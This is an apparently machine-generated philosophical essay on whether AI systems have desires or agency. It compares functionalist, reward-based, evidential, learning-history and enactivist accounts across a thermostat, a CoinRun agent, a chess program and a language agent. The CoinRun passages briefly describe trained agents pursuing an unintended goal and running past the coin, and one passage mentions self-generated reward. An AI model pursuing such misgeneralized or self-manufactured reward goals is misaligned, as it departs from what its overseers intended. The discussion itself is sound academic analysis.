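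Functionalists define a mental state by its role in a larger system, so whether they think an AI has desires depends on where they get their description of that role. David Lewis took it from everyday platitudes about the mind, and a language agent's files are designed to work as those platitudes describe. Psychofunctionalists take it from the scientific theory of human cognition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may not meet the psychofunctionalist standard, but critics call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic because it could deny desires to any creature built differently from humans.

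Another exception is the hedonic theory, according to which desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If language agents feel nothing, they have no desires on this theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that duty could move someone to act without any pleasure, and that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious.

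The weak point in their case is that a sentence in a file need not have the role its words suggest. A model that reads "You desire that the party goes well" might work towards a good party, or it might write what a character with that desire would typically do. The specification in the Codex run could instead have served as a record of what the user wanted. The agent would then have had a belief about Choi's wishes, and any desire it had would have been a lasting tendency in its weights to do what users ask. Fodor's conditions are still useful here, but applying them requires finding out which state plays which role.

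### Desire as a learning signal

Timothy Schroeder objects to defining desire by action. People can want a past event to have turned out differently, even though they can't change it, and they can act out of duty without wanting to. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* explains Schroeder's alternative, the reward theory of desire. On this theory, to desire something for its own sake is to be able to represent it, in perception or thought, and to use that ability to make it count as a reward. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly compare this to the discovery that water is H₂O. People knew desires by their effects on action and feeling long before they could identify them with states of the brain's reward system. A strong desire moves people more because it produces a larger reward signal, which has more influence on the part of the brain that starts movements.

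The theory does not cover wanting something as a means, such as wanting to catch a bus to help the environment. Haas therefore proposes that to desire something is to assign it either reward or expected value, without necessarily being aware of it. Grinding coffee beans isn't rewarding, but it has expected value because it leads to coffee.

CoinRun is a problem for both versions. The game's software issued the reward for touching the coin whether or not the agent represented the coin, and there was no reward signal after training. Training also produced an estimate of expected value, which might suit Haas's version better. But this estimate was highest just in front of the end wall, so on Haas's view the agents that ran through the wall would have wanted to be in the place they were leaving. A defender could say that an estimate of value is a desire only if it guides choices as the agent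 acts, which this one did not. That is a reasonable repair, but it means that labelling something "value" in a program's code does not show that it is a desire.

The reward theory also separates desire from persistence. The agent in the simulated playroom fits the theory quite well, because its own predictions determined whether a light or a bell counted as a reward, but it moved on from each toy after mastering it. A deployed coding agent typically gets no reward signal while it works, yet it may keep at one job for a day.

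### Reward as evidence

Schroeder's theory identifies what people want with what their reward system responds to. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that these are different things. The starting point is temporal-difference learning, in which a learner corrects its estimate V(s) of how good a situation is by the error

δ = [ r + V(s′) ] − V(s)

where r is the reward and s′ is the next situation. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, with a reward of 1. If it expected nothing, δ is 1 and its estimate for the sound rises to 1. The next time, the cheese is no surprise and δ is 0. Dopamine activity in the brain follows this error closely.

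It is hard to say what r corresponds to in a person. It should be simple enough to be innate, like the signal from a sweet taste, and it should also be what the person is ultimately trying to get. If people ultimately pursue the innate signals, then science and love are only means to more of them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that sets them off. If people instead pursue goals they have acquired, such as proving a theorem, something must explain how they learned to want those goals, because learning needs a target and a goal can't be the target of the learning that first produces it.

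De Font-Reaulx's solution is that reward signals are evidence about a quantity called basic value, which the mind estimates and tries to increase. De Font-Reaulx compares this to perception, where signals from the retina change our estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree's distance, not the retina. Other evidence can also change our estimate of basic value. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

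A calculation shows why such an agent would not press the button. Suppose you think a new food is equally likely to be good or bad for you, and that a pleasant taste is three times as likely if it is good. After one pleasant bite, you should think it 75% likely to be good. If you then learn that the maker adds a flavouring that makes everything taste pleasant, the taste is no longer evidence and you should go back to 50%. Someone whose ultimate aim was the taste would have no reason to change their mind. Similarly, a reward that an agent manufactures for itself gives it no evidence about basic value. An agent will still learn the wrong values if its signals are systematically misleading and it doesn't know it. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent for whom healthy eating has basic value but whose signal tracks sugar.

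De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size, and denies that this account needs real values for the mind to track. We could explain the behaviour of a man who optimises for holiness even if nothing in the world is holy.

Turner argued that a trained agent need not pursue reward, and this proposal suggests what a natural agent might pursue instead. It also holds that no particular outcome has terminal value, so years of work at one thing would show only that the agent has a stable estimate of its worth, which new evidence could overturn. Applying the account to a trained network would require finding a quantity inside it that drives its choices and falls when the network learns that a reward was a mistake. A policy trained by REINFORCE needs no such quantity, because the reward can directly strengthen the actions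 it took.

### A history of learning

Fred Dretske's condition concerns how a system came to act as it does. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty, and learns to eat them. A state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and learning connects that state to pecking because of that correlation. For Dretske, the state then amounts to a thought that red pellets are there, and eating them is an action. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating, but an engineer made that connection rather than the thermostat learning it.

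Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin (2022) gives a partial answer in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. Without the learning condition, both a thermostat and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, would be agents. Butlin admits that this answer is unsatisfying because it rests on our reluctance to call these things agents, but grants the condition to examine another problem.

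Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, meets them without pursuing anything. It learned to sort images into 1,000 categories through supervised learning, which adjusted its weights after each image to make the correct label more likely. Some pattern of activity in the network came to correlate with images of pandas, and training connected it to the output "panda" because of the correlation.

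Butlin's remedy is to require learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. Q-learning, a relative of the mouse's method that estimates the value of each action, does this in the corridor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every update moves an estimate all the way to its new value. On the first run to the right that reaches the reward, only the last step gets credit, and its estimate becomes 10. On the next run, the step before it gets an estimate of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it leads to a step worth 10. Over the following runs, the estimates for the earlier steps become 8.1, 7.29 and, for the first step, 6.56, which is now higher than the 1 for going left. AlexNet could not learn this way, because its answers in training had no effect on which image came next.

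Under this condition, a planner that works out the best route from a map its programmer supplied is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. A reinforcement learner remains an agent after its weights are fixed. A language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, though further training with reward can make it one. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their environment can be said to act for reasons.

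The hardest case is a second network trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, because its training never depended on the consequences of its actions. The chess network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead learned by imitating the results of searches, so it seems to be a copy of this kind. Butlin also holds that an exact replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent.

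A perfect copy of a system would lack the original's history but would return to its course after exactly the same disturbances. A condition on history may let us decide whether to call a system an agent, and it helps explain what caused the system's persistence, but it cannot identify anything that keeps the system going now.

Identifying an agent's goal from its training history can also yield a goal that does not fit its behaviour. On Butlin's account, the standard of success comes from the feedback that training promoted, which in CoinRun was the reward for the coin. An agent that runs past the coin to the far end would then be failing at its own goal, but an observer could better predict its next move by supposing that it was trying to move right.

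### Norms of its own

Enactivists explain minds through the activity by which living things maintain themselves. They object that someone else sets an artificial system's standards of success. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009. An agent must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. It must have norms that arise from this self-maintenance, because some things help it to continue and others threaten it. And it must be the source of its interactions with the environment and adjust them according to those norms.

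A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all of these conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane and chemical network that make it up. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it because of what it is, not because anyone decided so. The last condition rules out cases like a nurse caring for a patient in a hospital bed, where the care serves the patient's norms but the nurse does the acting.

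By these conditions ChatGPT is not an agent. People build and maintain it, an external error function shaped it, and it waits for a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that software that lets a model act in a loop makes the model more the source of its actions, but they hold that it still lacks a self to maintain and norms of its own. Its behaviour has the structure of purposeful behaviour, which it gets from human texts, but no purpose guides it. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that complex desires must be built from simpler ones, and that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and perhaps language models, have nothing at stake because they lack those simpler desires.

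Part of the evidence is now out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that language models never notice their own mistakes unless prompted, but the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem found a false statement in their own plan and corrected it. This does not refute the main argument, because humans had still given the agents the standard they used to correct it.

A more serious difficulty is that people want things that do nothing for their survival, and sometimes things that will kill them. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that norms can also come from a self-sustaining network of habits, which is how a philosopher can care about writing a good paper. But if habits are enough, it is less clear why the network has to be alive. The language agents that drifted in Arike and colleagues' experiments tended to continue the patterns in their own past actions. This is far from having an identity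 to protect, but it is a kind of self-sustaining activity that nobody designed as a goal.

### The man who turns on radios

In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was turned off. The man in this example, often called Radioman, sees nothing good about having the radios on. His state combines with his beliefs to cause action, just as a desire would, but it has no connection with anything else he cares about. Quinn's intuition was that the state gives Radioman no reason to turn on a radio.

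Butlin used the Radioman case in a 2024 paper to argue that having a goal is not enough for having a desire. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, summarises the argument. Butlin accepts that the Smallville agents are agents, because their memory and reflection let them learn which outputs serve their goals. Reflexion, a language agent built to evaluate its own attempts and use what it finds, is an even clearer example of agency. Butlin also accepts that such agents represent their goals, which ordinary reinforcement learners do only implicitly. But Radioman has a goal too, so if he lacks a desire, desires must require something more than goals.

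Butlin proposes two further conditions. First, the system must use the state in practical reasoning, so that its process for choosing actions succeeds or fails according to whether the actions serve the goal. Second, the system must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them coherent. In humans, a common reward signal underlies many desires, frustration pushes people to give up desires that conflict, and people endorse some of their desires on reflection and suppress others. According to the slides, the Smallville agents fail this second condition because their designers fixed their goals and their reflection works only on memories. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the same agents' goals as able to evolve, so the two sides may not agree about the example.

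Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that existing theories might be incomplete, but insist that any extra condition must be well motivated and have no unintuitive consequences. Otherwise anyone could rule out AI desires by requiring whatever AI systems happen to lack. But they also add a condition of their own, that a thing with mental states must not be like a marionette, whose every movement we explain by a puppeteer's beliefs and desires about that movement. Language agents meet this condition, since nobody has such beliefs and desires about each thing the agents write. If an example about a puppet can motivate this condition, an example about radios should be allowed to motivate another. The remaining question is whether the radio example motivates the conditions that Butlin proposes.

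The Radioman case gives little support to the condition about practical reasoning, because Radioman could reason very well about radios. He might, for example, fetch a ladder to reach one on a high shelf. A better reason for the condition is that a language model trained to predict text may be imitating an agent without reasoning towards the goal. Imitation and reasoning would lead to different actions if the action that people in stories usually take would fail and an unusual one would work. Training that rewards completed tasks should make a model more likely to choose what works, so recent coding agents may meet this condition even if the Smallville agents, which used the older gpt-3.5-turbo, did not.

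Goldstein and Levinstein also leave the question open in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They argue that language models represent the world, citing as one example a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein argue that beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act. For a chatbot, this means outputs stable enough that the best explanation for them is that they promote a goal. They find chatbots' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

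The coherence condition is closer to what Radioman lacks, but it covers both how well a desire fits with the rest of the mind now and how the mind acquired it. Suppose a blow to the head gave a second man the same disposition yesterday, but he now finds silent radios sad, weighs turning them on against his sleep, and is glad on reflection to be this way. It seems natural to say that he wants them on. Suppose a third man learned to turn on radios in the ordinary way, through years of reward, but the habit has long since lost its connection with anything he enjoys. He seems to want them on no more than Radioman does. These cases suggest that whether a disposition is a desire depends on how it fits with the rest of the mind now, not on how it was acquired. A newborn's hunger also supports this, since the baby did not acquire it by revising earlier desires.

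Another argument for integration does not depend on Radioman. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea argues that an agent needs mechanisms that stop one of its actions from undermining what it is trying to achieve with another. For example, a coding agent might have to make a program both fast and small. It stores a table of results, which makes the program 30 milliseconds faster but 200 megabytes larger. Later it deletes the table to save space, then notices that the program is slow and puts the table back. Each step serves one goal, but the agent makes no overall progress. If it consistently treated a millisecond as worth 5 megabytes, the time saved would be worth only 150 megabytes, less than the 200 the table takes up, so it would leave the table out.

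Shea points out that Dennett's view already requires coherence, because we can't predict a system from its goals if its behaviour has no unity of purpose. Accounts based on inner representations need to add this requirement, since a system could contain many well-formed goals that conflict. The need grows as systems become more sophisticated. Shea treats coherence, which humans often lack, as a matter of degree. For persistence, this is the most useful of the proposed additions, because a long task with several goals requires coherence. The small models in the BioBlue tests had too little of it, and often served one objective while neglecting another.

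To exclude compulsions, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrow Chris Heathwood's distinction between being merely disposed to do something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it arrived at the action by reasoning from its basic goals. Drug cravings and mindless habits would fail this test. But the test works only for actions that serve a further goal. Radioman's trip to fetch the ladder would pass, since he reasoned his way to it, but the test doesn't assess the pointless basic goal that the trip serves.

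Some philosophers think Radioman lacks a desire because he feels no attraction. If they are right, the dispute about language agents becomes a dispute about consciousness. Quinn's intuition is also about reasons, and a state might be a want without giving someone a reason to act, as people sometimes say of cravings they despise.

Radioman is persistent, and will keep turning on radios for as long as people keep turning them off. If Butlin is right that he has no desire to do so, then even a human being can steadily pursue an outcome without desiring it. If Butlin is wrong, "desire" can refer to a state unconnected to anything the person cares about, and we would learn little from finding such a state in a machine that we hadn't already learned from its behaviour.

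For a coding agent, the answer may also depend on which goal we ask about. The goal of meeting a design tool's specification came from a user's file, so the agent did not acquire it through any process that promotes coherence. The agent's tendency to finish what users ask for is a better candidate for a desire, since training shaped it together with many other tendencies, often through similar rewards.

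### Four verdicts on four systems

The table applies four of these accounts to a thermostat, a trained CoinRun agent, a chess program whose programmers wrote all its search and scoring rules, and a language agent with a goal file. The accounts from Dretske and Butlin and from the enactivists are about having goals or being an agent, which their defenders treat as more basic than desire. A dagger marks a verdict that depends on unsettled facts about the network's internals.

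The chess program best meets the representation requirement, because it has states that stand for positions and results, and it chooses moves by calculating with them. Nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent has a state that stands for the right-hand end as something to reach. It is unclear whether the language agent's model uses the sentence in the file as a goal. The model might also have learned an internal signal that works like reward during a run, since some transformers learn from their input while their weights stay fixed. The CoinRun agent could not have learned such a signal, because it keeps nothing from one step to the next.

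| What the account requires | Thermostat | CoinRun agent | Chess program | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A meaningful inner state in the role of a desire (Fodor) | no | unknown† | yes, within chess | probably† |
| An outcome that counts as a reward in the system's own learning (Schroeder) | no | no | no | probably not† |
| Learning that is sensitive to later effects (Dretske, as Butlin amends him) | no | yes, with reward as the goal | no | yes, if training rewarded the results of many-step tasks |
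| Norms that the system generates by maintaining itself (Barandiaran and Almendros) | no | no | no | no |
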